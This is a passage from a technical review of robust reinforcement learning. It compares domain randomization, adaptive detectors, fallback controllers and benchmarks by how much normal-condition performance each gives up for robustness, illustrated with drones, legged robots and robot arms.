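| 30% | 60.0 (0.0%) | 53.6 | 74.0 (0.1%) | 62.9 |
| Ranges for both drones | 64.7 (5.4%) | 49.3 | 76.8 (1.2%) | 61.1 |

In simulation, randomizing by 10% reduced base return by about 1% on the smaller drone and 7% on the larger one. Randomizing by 30% reduced it by about a quarter on both. Wider ranges also made crashes rarer, but the crash penalty was only 10 points. On the larger drone, the penalty would have to be roughly 650 points higher for the policy trained with 20% randomization to have a better return than the one trained with none.

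On the real drones, the policies trained without randomization passed 5 to 13 gates, compared with at least 35 for those trained with 10%, 20% or 30% randomization. The policy that performed best in the simulated base environment was therefore the least reliable on the real machine in ordinary flight. If the engineers treat the real drone in calm air as the base environment, some randomization is essential for good base performance. Increasing it from 10% to 30%, however, lowers return by 10% on the smaller drone and 13% on the larger one, whose average speed also fell from 8.7 to 7.0 m/s.

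The policy for both drones flew the larger drone faster than the 30% policy did, even though it trained on wider ranges for many parameters. This may be because each motor's strength varied independently in the 30% policy's training, while the motors differed much less from one another in training for both drones. As with the rectangular uncertainty sets, independent variation may have added difficult combinations that real drones seldom have.

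Ferede and colleagues also gave the policy for both drones its recent actions or states, or even the true parameter values, but none of these clearly improved its return. Knowing the parameters should have removed the need for compromise, so much of the loss may have come from difficulty in learning. The researchers suggest that longer training or better settings might have changed the result.

Another drone study, *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), also found that moderate ranges worked best. With little or no randomization, the drone flew stably but held its height less accurately, while very wide ranges made control much worse. The study recommends varying mass, inertia and motor properties by 10% to 20%.

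The loss of speed can also depend on how the policy produces movement. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) tested simulated four-legged robots commanded to run at 4 m/s. Randomization slowed a policy with an explicit periodic gait from 3.87 to 2.86 m/s and reduced its falls from two in eight runs to none. It slowed a network that controlled the joints directly only from 3.86 to 3.78 m/s and reduced its falls from one in eight runs to none. These speeds exclude runs that ended in falls. Each comes from a single trained policy, so the difference may partly reflect chance in training.

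### What randomization changed for two bicycles

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera et al., 2026) compares a policy trained with randomization to one trained without it, both tested in undisturbed simulations of mountain-bike trails. The randomized policy was slightly faster, averaging 2.71 m/s against 2.60, but fell more often. On the easiest trails, its survival rate was 94%, compared with 95% for the policy trained without randomization. On the hardest trails, the rates were 78% and 88%.

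The paper calls these survival rates comparable, but the randomized policy fell almost twice as often on the hardest trails. That gap is too large to be chance variation in the tests, which used 4,000 simulated robots at each difficulty level, but it could still be chance variation in training, because the comparison uses only one training run of each kind. On the real robot, policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately, so their advantage in simulation didn't carry over.

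The *CycleRL* comparison seems to show a similar loss. In undisturbed simulation, its bicycle stayed balanced in 99.99% of episodes without randomization and in 99.90% with it. But the version without randomization also trained on much less varied speed and steering commands and starting positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of physical variation. Training with varied commands alone gives a fairer baseline:

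| Training | Stayed balanced | Heading error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 99.99% | 5.16° | 0.49 m/s |
| Varied commands only | 99.19% | 1.72° | 0.20 m/s |
| Full randomization | 99.90% | 1.15° | 0.18 m/s |

Full randomization improved all three measures compared with varying the commands alone. Most of the steering improvement came from practising different commands, and varying the bicycle, its starting position and the terrain as well caused no visible loss.

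### Choosing the breadth automatically

Finding good ranges by hand can take a long time. Jenelten and colleagues spent several months adjusting the randomization and an indoor test course to make their robot cautious enough to avoid damage but bold enough to finish. Automatic domain randomization adjusts the ranges during training instead. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced the method, which works as follows:

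1. Start with parameter values measured on the real robot and little or no variation.
2. In some runs, set one parameter to the end of its current range and draw the others as usual.
3. If the policy does well enough in these runs, extend that end of the range. If it does badly, pull the end back.

*DeXtreme* (2022), which trained a robot hand to turn objects, widened a randomization range when the hand averaged more than 20 consecutive successes at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the average fell below five. *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022) used a simpler version, extending a range by a fixed amount whenever performance at its edge passed a threshold. *HORIZON* (2026) saved the policy before each expansion and restored the saved copy if the expansion failed.

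These rules limit how badly the policy may do at the ends of the ranges, but they don't limit how much base return it may lose. A hand that could manage 40 successes under base conditions might drop to 25 under those same conditions while the ranges kept widening. The runs at the ends also give extreme conditions extra weight. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) reports that these runs took up half of the training time in the original version.

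Tiboni and colleagues propose a method called DORAEMON, which makes the parameter distribution as spread out as possible while keeping the success rate at or above a required level $p_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\pi,\rho}\ H(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{success}\mid\pi,\rho)\ge p_{\min}.$$

Here $H(\rho)$ is the entropy of the distribution, which is highest when all allowed parameter values are equally likely. The designer defines success, for example as a return above some threshold. After each batch of runs, an ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy. The method then uses importance weights to estimate how often the policy would succeed under a slightly wider distribution, and widens the distribution only as far as the estimated success rate stays at or above $p_{\min}$. If the success rate is already below $p_{\min}$, the method first searches for a nearby distribution that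 raises it.

In one test, a robot arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target while 17 parameters varied, including the box's mass and centre of mass. The simulated tests drew parameters from their full ranges, and the real tests used 30 pushes for each method.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Fixed wide ranges | 0.02% | 0% |
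| Automatic domain randomization | 30% | 27% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

None of the ten policies trained on the fixed wide ranges learned anything useful. On six simulated control tasks, DORAEMON also outperformed training on fixed wide ranges, even where its distribution became just as wide. Starting with easy conditions and gradually adding harder ones therefore avoids some of the losses that might look like an unavoidable tradeoff between breadth and performance.

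The definition of success determines how much performance the policy may give up. On the one-legged hopper, Tiboni and colleagues set the return threshold to 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800 and required success in half of the runs. In each case the method gave up about as much performance as the threshold allowed in exchange for a wider distribution. The threshold is easier to interpret than a range of masses, but it applies to the median run across all training conditions, not to base return. A designer who wants to protect base return has to measure it separately and set a minimum for it. Tiboni and colleagues also suggest keeping the distribution centred on known parameter values when they are available, though this makes the optimization harder.

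A required success rate also doesn't reflect how bad the failures are. This is useful when no policy can succeed in some conditions, because those failures can't dominate the objective, but it gives little protection against rare disasters. Suppose the delivery company counts a return of at least 5 as a success and requires success on half of all flights. The fast drone meets this requirement even if half of the training flights include a gust and it crashes on all of those flights. If the company requires success on 99% of flights, the fast drone meets the requirement only if at most 1% of flights include a gust, while the slow drone meets it however common gusts are.

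## Policies that detect danger and change behaviour

With a perfect gust sensor, the delivery drone would earn 10 in calm air and 6 in the gust, with no trade-off. A real detector misses some gusts and raises some false alarms. Suppose the drone flies slowly whenever the detector raises an alarm. If the detector catches a fraction $d$ of gusts and raises a false alarm on a fraction $f$ of calm flights, the returns are

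$$B=10-2f,\qquad W=6-506(1-d).$$

With 90% detection and 5% false alarms, the drone earns 9.9 in calm air and −44.6 in the gust. A drone without a detector could also earn 9.9 in calm air by flying slowly on a random 5% of flights, but it would earn about −475 in the gust.

Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The engineers still face a trade-off, now in choosing that threshold, because a lower one catches more gusts but slows more calm flights. If gusts hit one flight in 10,000, only about one alarm in 560 is real, and the drone averages 9.89, slightly less than the 9.95 it would earn by always flying fast. This detector raises the plain average only if gusts hit more than about one flight in 4,600.

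### How well detectors work

A detector can learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a detector that works as follows:

1. Train a network on normal runs to predict the next state from the current state and action.
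2. During deployment, measure how improbable each actual next state was according to the network.
3. Compare this with the usual value at the same point in a normal run, since prediction errors vary during a run even when nothing is wrong.
4. Average the result over the last 20 steps and raise an alarm if it passes the threshold.

A variant that also predicts backwards, from the next state to the previous one, had the lowest false-alarm rate of 15 detectors tested on six simulated tasks. It flagged 12.8% of normal steps when its threshold was set to detect 95% of disturbed ones. The simpler version had a similar error rate and responded sooner.

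These rates are per step. If a detector made 100 independent checks per flight, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of calm flights would have at least one false alarm. A drone that slowed down for a few seconds after each alarm would lose much less than one that stayed slow for the rest of the flight.

Some published detection rates are probably too high. Many tests compare a detector's scores before and after a disturbance begins in the same run, but scores often drift upwards anyway. When Mittag and colleagues applied this kind of test to runs with no disturbance, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find one.

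### Inferring the conditions from recent experience

As well as raising an alarm, a policy with memory can estimate how heavy or slippery things are and adjust its movements. Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, trained a four-legged robot to do this, using domain randomization to vary the conditions. In simulation, an encoder network compresses the true friction, payload, motor strength and joint errors into eight numbers, $z$, and the policy learns to walk well given $z$. These true values are not available on a real robot, so another network learns to estimate $z$ from the last 16 steps, about a third of a second.

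This estimate is reliable only in conditions like those in training. GRAM therefore produces several estimates from the same history and uses their spread, $u$, to measure uncertainty. The policy receives

$$\hat z=\alpha\,\bar z+(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{rob}},\qquad \alpha=e^{-\beta\max(u-\delta,\,0)},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average estimate and $z_{\text{rob}}$ is a fixed input that selects robust behaviour. The policy learned this behaviour in training runs where an adversary pushed the robot. The researchers chose $\delta$ and $\beta$ so that, in familiar conditions, about 10% of steps shift at least slightly towards robust behaviour and 1% shift almost completely. These are the method's false alarms.

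The table shows simulated returns on a scale from 0 to 1. Familiar conditions fall within the training ranges. The harder conditions include heavier loads, slopes, rough ground and frozen joints.

| Policy | Familiar | Moderately unfamiliar | Very unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive only | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Robust only | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM without the uncertainty step | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
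| Switch between separate adaptive and robust policies | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

GRAM lost 0.02 in familiar conditions, compared with 0.07 for the robust policy, and did almost as well as that policy in the hardest ones. Most of this benefit seems to come from training one network for both kinds of behaviour, since the uncertainty step added only 0.03 in the hardest conditions.

Switching between two separately trained policies gave no extra robustness, perhaps because the robust policy had to take over in the middle of movements it had not been trained on. GRAM mixed both behaviours within its training runs, and when the researchers kept them in separate runs, its score in the hardest conditions fell to 0.46.

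On a real robot, GRAM succeeded in all 15 attempts at three difficult tasks, compared with 12 for the robust policy and two for the adaptive one. Many of the adaptive policy's failures came when the surface changed under the robot. The adaptive policy's advantage in simulation did not carry over even to undisturbed six-metre walks, which it completed in 8.62 seconds, compared with 8.07 for the robust policy and 7.95 for GRAM.

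### Identifying what it can and staying robust to the rest

A policy can detect some conditions without risking harm, but not all of them. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that must put a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, while the farther one takes every size. The arm can use a few movements to learn how strongly it responds to commands, but it can learn the peg's size only by trying to insert it. It should therefore adapt to the strength of its response and choose a box that is safe for any plausible peg.

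SIRSA starts with a rough range for each unknown parameter. At every step, several networks estimate the parameters from recent experience, and the average and spread of their estimates define a new uncertainty set. The policy receives this set as an input and learns to maximize CVaR over the conditions in it. The ranges soon narrow for parameters that the networks can identify, so the policy stays cautious only about the others.

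Xie and colleagues tested policies on 20 new uncertainty sets, drawing 50 environments from each. The table gives the lowest return in a set, then the mean. The "identification only" policy maximizes the average return, and the "robust only" policy receives the initial uncertainty set but does not narrow it.

| Method | Half-cheetah: lowest, mean | Peg insertion: lowest, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Identification only | 3,774, 4,393 | 73.7, 101.3 |
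| Robust only | 3,806, 4,477 | 70.6, 96.9 |
| SIRSA | 4,146, 4,872 | 83.4, 109.5 |
| Policy given the true parameters | 4,246, 4,851 | 78.2, 122.0 |

SIRSA improved both the lowest and the mean return, so robustness did not require the losses seen with the other methods. On the half-cheetah, it did about as well as a policy that knew the true parameters. In peg insertion, a policy that knew them had a mean return 12.5 points higher than SIRSA's, but its lowest return was no higher. These means are taken over many environments and do not measure return in the base environment.

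In a simpler navigation task, identification beat robust training when only the agent's speed was uncertain, because one step was enough to measure the speed. Robust training did better when only the size of an obstacle was uncertain, because the agent had to hit the obstacle to learn its size.

SIRSA also coped with parameters that changed every 50 steps. However, training requires the true parameters of each simulated environment, and the experiments included only parameters that the agent could identify almost at once or not at all. A policy may need to make deliberate test movements to identify other parameters.

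### Choosing from a set of policies

A machine that can survive a few bad runs can also choose among several policies by trying them, as Kumar and colleagues did. They tested five policies on a half-cheetah that had to reach a goal. Without disturbance, the best policy returned −72 and the worst −133. Under a brief force of 500 units, the one that had been worst did best, returning −284, while the one that had been best returned −670. At 900 units all five did badly, so the choice hardly mattered.

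Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, use a similar idea against attackers who falsify observations. During training, they build a set of policies one at a time. At each step, they search for an attacker and a new policy that does much better against that attacker than any policy already in the set, then add the new policy. They aim for the set to include a good response to weak attacks as well as strong ones.

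All the policies have equal weights at the start of deployment. Before each episode, the method draws a policy at random according to the weights, then uses the episode's return to update the weights. The table compares a set of five policies with WocaR-PPO, the strongest earlier method on most of the tasks. Each entry gives the return without an attack, followed by the return under the strongest attack tested.

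| Robot | WocaR-PPO | Set of five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 → 2,579 | 3,652 → 2,896 |
| Walker | 4,156 → 2,722 | 6,319 → 5,803 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,032 → 4,269 | 7,095 → 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 → 3,164 | 5,769 → 4,312 |

The set did better in every case, though its advantage under attack on the half-cheetah was small compared with the variation between episodes. Training took about twice as long as for earlier methods. Finding the best policy for a given attacker took up to 800 episodes.

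The theory gives only weak guarantees at this scale. For a run of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a set of $K$ policies and $T$ episodes, the average loss compared with the best single policy in the set is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}.$$

With five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 20% of the highest possible return. Liu and colleagues also prove that some problems need at least $2^H$ policies to come close to the best response to every attacker. Three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods on these robots.

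Comparing performance with that of the best single policy also hides rare dangers. When gusts are rare enough, the fast policy is the best single policy, so the weights would favour it just before a gust arrived.

### A fast controller with a safe fallback

Engineers can instead run the fast controller until a switching rule transfers control to a safer one. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches to a certified backup when it predicts a loss of safety. *Recovery RL* trains a network to estimate the probability of a future safety violation and switches to a recovery policy when the estimate is too high. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes another version, which calculates the states the machine could soon reach and switches if any of them is unsafe.

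Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, propose a rule for tasks where a machine must reach a goal and stay there. It uses the value estimate that the fast policy learned in training:

1. If the estimated value of the current state exceeds the stored value by at least a set amount, use the fast policy and store the new value.
2. Otherwise, use the fast policy with probability $p\lambda^t$, where $t$ is the time step and $\lambda$ is below 1.
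3. In all other cases, use the fallback.

The value estimate has an upper limit, so the first rule can apply only a finite number of times. The second adds at most $p/(1-\lambda)$ uses on average, or 100 with $p=1$ and $\lambda=0.99$. The fallback therefore eventually takes over permanently, so if it can always reach the goal, the combination will too. In four simulated tasks, the method could reach the goal at the maximum possible rate and still perform well. The guarantee does not cover what happens on the way, so a drone could hit a wall, survive and still satisfy the guarantee by reaching the goal later.

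The fallback may have to take over often. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a learned policy controls a power network and hands over to a conventional optimizer when it is too uncertain. At one setting, the optimizer took over in 61.5% of test episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess constraint cost in critical states. At a more cautious setting, it took over in 75.8% of episodes and removed 94.0% of that cost.

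### Adding robustness after training

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) describes a method for making an existing policy more robust without retraining it. The method needs the policy, its value estimates and several learned models of the environment. Before each action, it simulates possible plans and moves every predicted state a short distance in the direction that lowers its estimated value. It then picks the plan that does best despite these changes. The simulation stops where the models' predictions disagree too much. Without this stopping rule, the method did worse than the original policy on a simulated reaching arm.

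With it, performance fell less when the researchers changed the arm's damping and gearing, or the one-legged hopper's mass and friction. On the hopper, allowing larger changes to the predicted states helped up to a point, but doubling the allowed distance from 0.06 to 0.12 reduced performance.

The paper plots undisturbed returns as curves but gives no single figure for the base return lost. The loss can be severe. During tuning, the researchers increased the allowed distance until undisturbed performance collapsed, then made the simulations stop earlier to restore it, and repeated this until robustness stopped improving. But the original policy remains intact, so engineers could switch the method on only after an alarm and lose nothing the rest of the time.

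The extra planning also takes time. On a fast graphics card, computing each action took 0.015 seconds for the arm and 0.09 seconds for the hopper. GRAM's walking robot needs a new action every 0.02 seconds, so the hopper's planner would be too slow for it.

### Learning when to be cautious

A designer may not know what the safe behaviour is. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a policy could discover it. In one task, the policy sees a handwritten digit and earns a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. It can also ask for help, which always earns 0.25. After training on digits, it sees pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct. An ordinary learned policy asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures.

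The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions are similar for familiar digits and for the reward for help, but differ on what naming a digit would earn when the picture shows a shoe. The most cautious method repeatedly draws 20 networks and improves the policy for whichever one predicts the lowest return. When it computed a separate policy for each picture, it asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. When one policy covered all the clothing pictures, it asked for help with only 29% of them.

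This caution lowered performance on familiar digits, more so with less training data. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, the most cautious policy named 96.6% of digits correctly, compared with 99.4% for one that maximized average reward. With a tenth of the data, the figures were 88.8% and 98.7%. Caution reduced total reward, including the reward for asking for help, by about 2% in the first case and 8% in the second. With 1% of the data, making the method more robust no longer made it ask for help more often with unfamiliar pictures.

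In a driving task, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but later on the road. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, although nobody had specified that slowing down was safe. The method assumes that the car's dynamics are known and only the rewards are uncertain, so it would not prepare a drone for a gust that changes how the drone moves.

### When a cautious policy is still necessary

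Detecting a danger helps only if the drone can still recover from it. Suppose a gust accelerates the drone sideways at 10 m/s² and, after recognizing it, the drone can slow its drift at 5 m/s². If recognition takes $t$ seconds, the drone drifts $5t^2$ metres before it responds and another $10t^2$ metres before it stops. A detector that needs 20 readings at 50 per second takes 0.4 seconds, so the drone must always stay at least 2.4 metres from the walls. Halving the delay reduces this distance to 0.6 metres. A faster detector therefore reduces the performance sacrificed for robustness, but the drone must still fly with some caution in ordinary conditions.

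Mittag and colleagues point out that a slowly developing fault looks almost normal at first, so a detector may respond only after the drone has lost much of its margin. A policy may also detect an unfamiliar condition without being able to handle it. GRAM's return fell from 0.92 to 0.58 in the hardest conditions, and Queeney and colleagues warn that its robust behaviour depends on how well the training adversary represents real dangers.

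An adversary can also make danger look normal. Even without an adversary, the cautious digit policy often failed to ask for help with letters that resemble digits, such as "o" and "s". If the drone's readings before it chooses a speed are equally likely in calm air and before a gust, every detector has $d=f$. The returns are then $10-2f$ in calm air and $6-506(1-f)$ with a gust, the same as if the drone flew slowly on a random fraction $f$ of flights.

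In that case, only a policy that is cautious from the start can protect the drone. The same is true if the first warning is the crash, or if no fallback can recover from the states that fast flying reaches. Caution may also be the better choice when a detector works fairly well. To earn at least 0 on average in the gust, the drone needs a detector that catches 98.8% of gusts in time. Always flying slowly also earns at least 0 on average in the gust, without any detector, but it lowers base return by two points.

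## What benchmarks show about the price of robustness

Most results so far come from papers that introduce a method and test it on tasks chosen for that paper. Benchmarks run many methods on the same tasks, so they should give a better comparison of how much base return each method loses in exchange for robustness. However, the largest benchmarks concentrate on performance under disturbance, so drawing conclusions about base return from them takes some care.

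### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a benchmark scores three drone controllers from 0 to 100 in calm air and in gusts of three strengths:

| Controller | Calm | Mild | Strong | Violent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 80 | 50 | 15 | 60 |
| Robust A | 80 | 78 | 62 | 40 | 65 |
| Robust B | 95 | 85 | 55 | 25 | 65 |

The two robust controllers have the same average, five points above the ordinary one. But A scores 15 points lower than the ordinary controller in calm air, where B matches it. If the benchmark averages only over the gusts, A scores highest with 60, against 55 for B and 48 for the ordinary controller, and the average leaves out A's loss in calm air. Yet if 97% of real flights are calm and each strength of gust accounts for 1%, A averages about 79 and the other two about 94. A benchmark therefore needs to report base return and the return at each severity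 separately.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a library for testing agents against attackers who falsify observations. The library can record return at each attack strength, starting from zero, and can also summarise the results as the area under the resulting curve, which has the same weakness as the average above. In 192 combinations of attack and defence on a simulated lunar lander and a motorway, some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop. These defences process every observation, even when there is no attack. One of them rounds each reading to one of 16 levels, so the lander always has to fly on coarser readings, and only the return at zero attack strength isolates the loss this causes.

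An average can also hide poor performance in dangerous conditions. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a non-robust learner had good average returns on simulated robots but an extreme drop in performance in the worst case.

The methods also need equal training, but the same number of steps can take very different amounts of computing time. On a simulated walker, Chen and colleagues timed two million steps of PPO at 0.8 hours and one million steps of SAC at 1.6 hours on the same type of graphics processor, so SAC took about four times as long per step. Researchers can also bias a comparison by tuning the robust method carefully and running the ordinary one with default settings. The ordinary policy then falls short of the best base return, so robustness appears to reduce base return less than it does, or even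 to increase it.

Several training runs are necessary because two runs of the same method can produce very different scores. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing two methods with five runs each leaves an uncertainty of about 12 points either way in the difference between their average scores. Reducing that to five points takes about 31 runs of each. Most benchmarks lack the compute for that many, so they can detect a large loss of base return on a single task but not a small one.

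### Average and worst-case returns in RRLS

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, made one of the first systematic comparisons of average and worst-case return. They built every method on the same standard algorithm, TD3, and trained each for five million steps with ten random seeds. For each robot, they varied three physical parameters, such as torso mass and ground friction, and tested the policies on an evenly spaced grid of combinations.

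The table gives the average and lowest returns over the grid, in that order. RARL is the adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues. M2TD3 trains an adversary to search for the parameter values with the lowest estimated return.

| Robot | TD3 (ordinary) | RARL | M2TD3 | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,600, −124 | 4,651, 960 | 5,577, 2,323 | 7,501, 20 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,351, −546 | 207, −212 | 4,001, 2,032 | 6,170, 2,211 |
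| Hopper | 733, 69 | 276, 170 | 1,193, 274 | 1,688, 245 |
| Walker | 2,965, 114 | 2,493, 360 | 4,311, 2,214 | 4,611, 1,318 |

RARL raised the worst-case return on all four robots but lowered the average on three. On the half-cheetah, it lost 2,144 points of average return and gained 334 in the worst case, and the robot hardly runs under the resulting policy. M2TD3 improved on ordinary training in both average and worst-case return on every robot. On the ant, a designer would have to choose between M2TD3 and domain randomization, which scored 1,923 points higher on average but 2,303 lower in the worst case. On the half-cheetah, randomization beat M2TD3 on both measures, though its small worst-case lead is well within the variation between runs. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that the half-cheetah is stable enough to cope with changes in mass and friction, so training for the worst case adds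 little.

None of these figures is a base return. The ant's torso has a mass of 0.33 in the base environment, but the grid runs from 0.1 to 3.0, so more than 90% of the range is heavier than the base value. One of its front legs can be 75 times as heavy as normal. TD3 was trained only on the normal ant, and its low average mainly reflects its poor performance on very heavy ants. It could have the best base return of the four methods and still come last in this table.

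The benchmark also included a version of Tessler and colleagues' action-robust training, in which an adversary interferes with the robot's commands. The half-cheetah trained this way earned 10,990 against its own adversary. The method probably gave up little base return, since the half-cheetah would likely earn at least as much without interference. But on the grid of masses and frictions, the same method averaged 1,389, and its lowest return, −819, was worse than ordinary training's. It would therefore be the wrong kind of protection for a robot that might have to carry loads.

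Measurement noise also biases the lowest return on a grid downward. If a policy truly earns 1,000 points in each of 1,000 test environments, and each return is measured with a standard error of 100, the lowest measured return will be about 680. Evaluators can avoid this bias by using one set of episodes to find the worst environment and new episodes to measure the return there.

### Disturbances in training and in testing

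Robust-Gymnasium (Gu et al., 2025), a collection of more than 60 tasks, covers more kinds of disturbance than RRLS but measures less about each. Its experiments use three to five seeds, mostly show average returns during training, and do not systematically search for the worst case.

The benchmarks follow two main protocols. One applies the disturbance in both training and testing, and the other applies it only in testing. As the noise increased, ordinary PPO's return on the half-cheetah fell quickly under both protocols, and more quickly when it had not trained with the noise. Measuring the price of robustness requires training a policy with the disturbance and then testing it without, which neither protocol does.

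In a supplementary experiment, Gu and colleagues added random noise to the half-cheetah's rewards during training. Their results suggest that policies trained this way may do better in the clean test than policies trained without noise. The evidence is weak because there were so few training runs, but it is relevant to why robust training sometimes raises base return, which I discuss below.

In another experiment, a language model acted as the adversary. It was given a description of the task, the robot's current state and its reward, and it output a false state for the policy to see. This lowered the return of a simulated ant more than uniform random noise did. A policy might therefore withstand random noise but fail against an adversary's false states, and a benchmark with only random noise would overrate it. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and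 Training* (2024) describes both RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as promising but young, with limited adoption so far.

### RobustRLlib

The most extensive comparison is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. Its main experiment covers 20 algorithms, six ordinary and 14 robust, on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Half of the tests are for online methods, which learn by interacting with a simulator, and half are for offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. The researchers trained each algorithm with five seeds and ran 20 episodes per seed in each of 220 changed environments. They put returns on a common scale where, for most of the walking robots, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert one.

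The changes fall into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. The robust methods scored higher than the ordinary ones at every level. From the mildest level to the most severe, both groups' scores fell and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1. One reason may be that some of the mildest tests resemble the robust methods' training. The domain-randomized version of SAC, for example, trained on walking robots with changes of up to 10%, so the mildest tests were at the edge of its training range and all the others were outside it.

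How much of this lead comes from robustness? Each robust method builds on an ordinary learner, and some of these learners are stronger than others. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second comparison between each method and its own base learner, where a matching one existed:

| Type of robust method | Lead over the six ordinary methods | Gain over its own base learner (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
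| Online, changes how the policy learns | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, changes the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changes how the policy learns | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

The three methods in the last row have the largest lead in the table, but they all build on IQL, a strong offline learner. About three quarters of their lead comes from IQL itself, and the rest is not clearly different from zero. The online gains are more convincing, although the second column is based on only one to three methods per row.

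Some of the online results are harder to interpret because the methods trained for different numbers of steps. PPO trained for two million steps, while two robust methods built on it, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about five million, following their original papers. On most tasks, ATLA-SA also uses a memory of the last 100 steps, which plain PPO lacks. These two methods make up most of the first row, so part of its 5.5-point gain may come from longer training or from memory. The methods in the second row trained for as many steps as their base learners and still gained 6.6 points.

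All of these figures come from changed environments. The tests also included the unchanged ones, but the paper shows those scores only in plots and leaves them out of its main comparison. The 10.3-point lead therefore doesn't show that the robust methods do better in the base environment, though it is some evidence that they don't do much worse there. If they had lost much base return on average, they would probably not be 10 points ahead after a 10% change in gravity, unless the ordinary methods collapsed at the first small change. Some of them may have, and part of the lead comes from stronger base learners, so the robust methods may still lose a moderate amount of base return.

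### Single and combined disturbances

Chen and colleagues also tested the hopper under one type of disturbance at a time. Among the online methods, domain-randomized SAC did best when the dynamics changed, as expected, but it also did best when the robot's commands arrived late, although its training never included delays. ATLA-SA, which trained on false observations, led on both false observations and altered actions. Some protection evidently carries over from one type of danger to another, but it is hard to guess which type from a method's design.

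Combined disturbances were much harder to handle. One combination, based on the conditions engineers used to train a real humanoid, altered the hopper's friction, mass and motor strength, and added occasional pushes, motor noise and a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds). The best online and best offline methods both fell below half of their base scores. The delay alone removed about two thirds of the score. Delay matters so much here because a hopper that corrects its balance too late falls over, whereas a robot arm might just move a little later.

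Disturbances at the same severity level are not necessarily equally difficult. The researchers also tested a large model that controls two robot arms from camera images, scoring how closely it reproduced a demonstrated task. It kept 95% of its undisturbed performance under the strongest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest blur. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, but barely reduced performance. To anchor the levels, Chen and colleagues measured command delay and noise on the real machine and found that both corresponded to the second of their four levels. This comparison is more informative than a percentage because engineers can use it to identify which tests are milder than ordinary operation.

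### A drawer that both policies could open

In another experiment, a robot arm had to open a drawer under 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as stronger friction or a longer delay. Some policies were trained with DR-PPO, which is PPO with domain randomization. Others were trained with SPiDR-PPO, which adds a limit on joint strain, with an extra penalty wherever the randomized simulators make different predictions about what will happen next. Both groups succeeded in 99.6% of episodes.

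SPiDR-PPO stayed within the joint limit in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO, which was not trained to respect the limit, never did. Both had the same amount of training, and adding the safety constraint did not lower the success rate. An engineer who saw only the success rates would have no reason to prefer either policy, and might put DR-PPO on a real arm and strain its joints.

### Does robust training raise base return?

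Several earlier results seemed to show gains in robustness with no loss of base performance. Adversarial training raised undisturbed returns on some of Pinto and colleagues' robots, and action-robust training did so on most of Tessler and colleagues' tasks. In Gu and colleagues' tests on a simulated walker, a safe-learning algorithm called PCRPO also scored higher with noise in its actions or its measured costs than without any, but noise in its observations lowered its reward. By contrast, Ferede and colleagues' racing drones lost about a quarter of their simulated base return at the widest randomization.

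If robust training raises base return, ordinary training had not found the best policy for the base environment. It is still unclear why, and whether a method that uses fewer resources would have helped as much.

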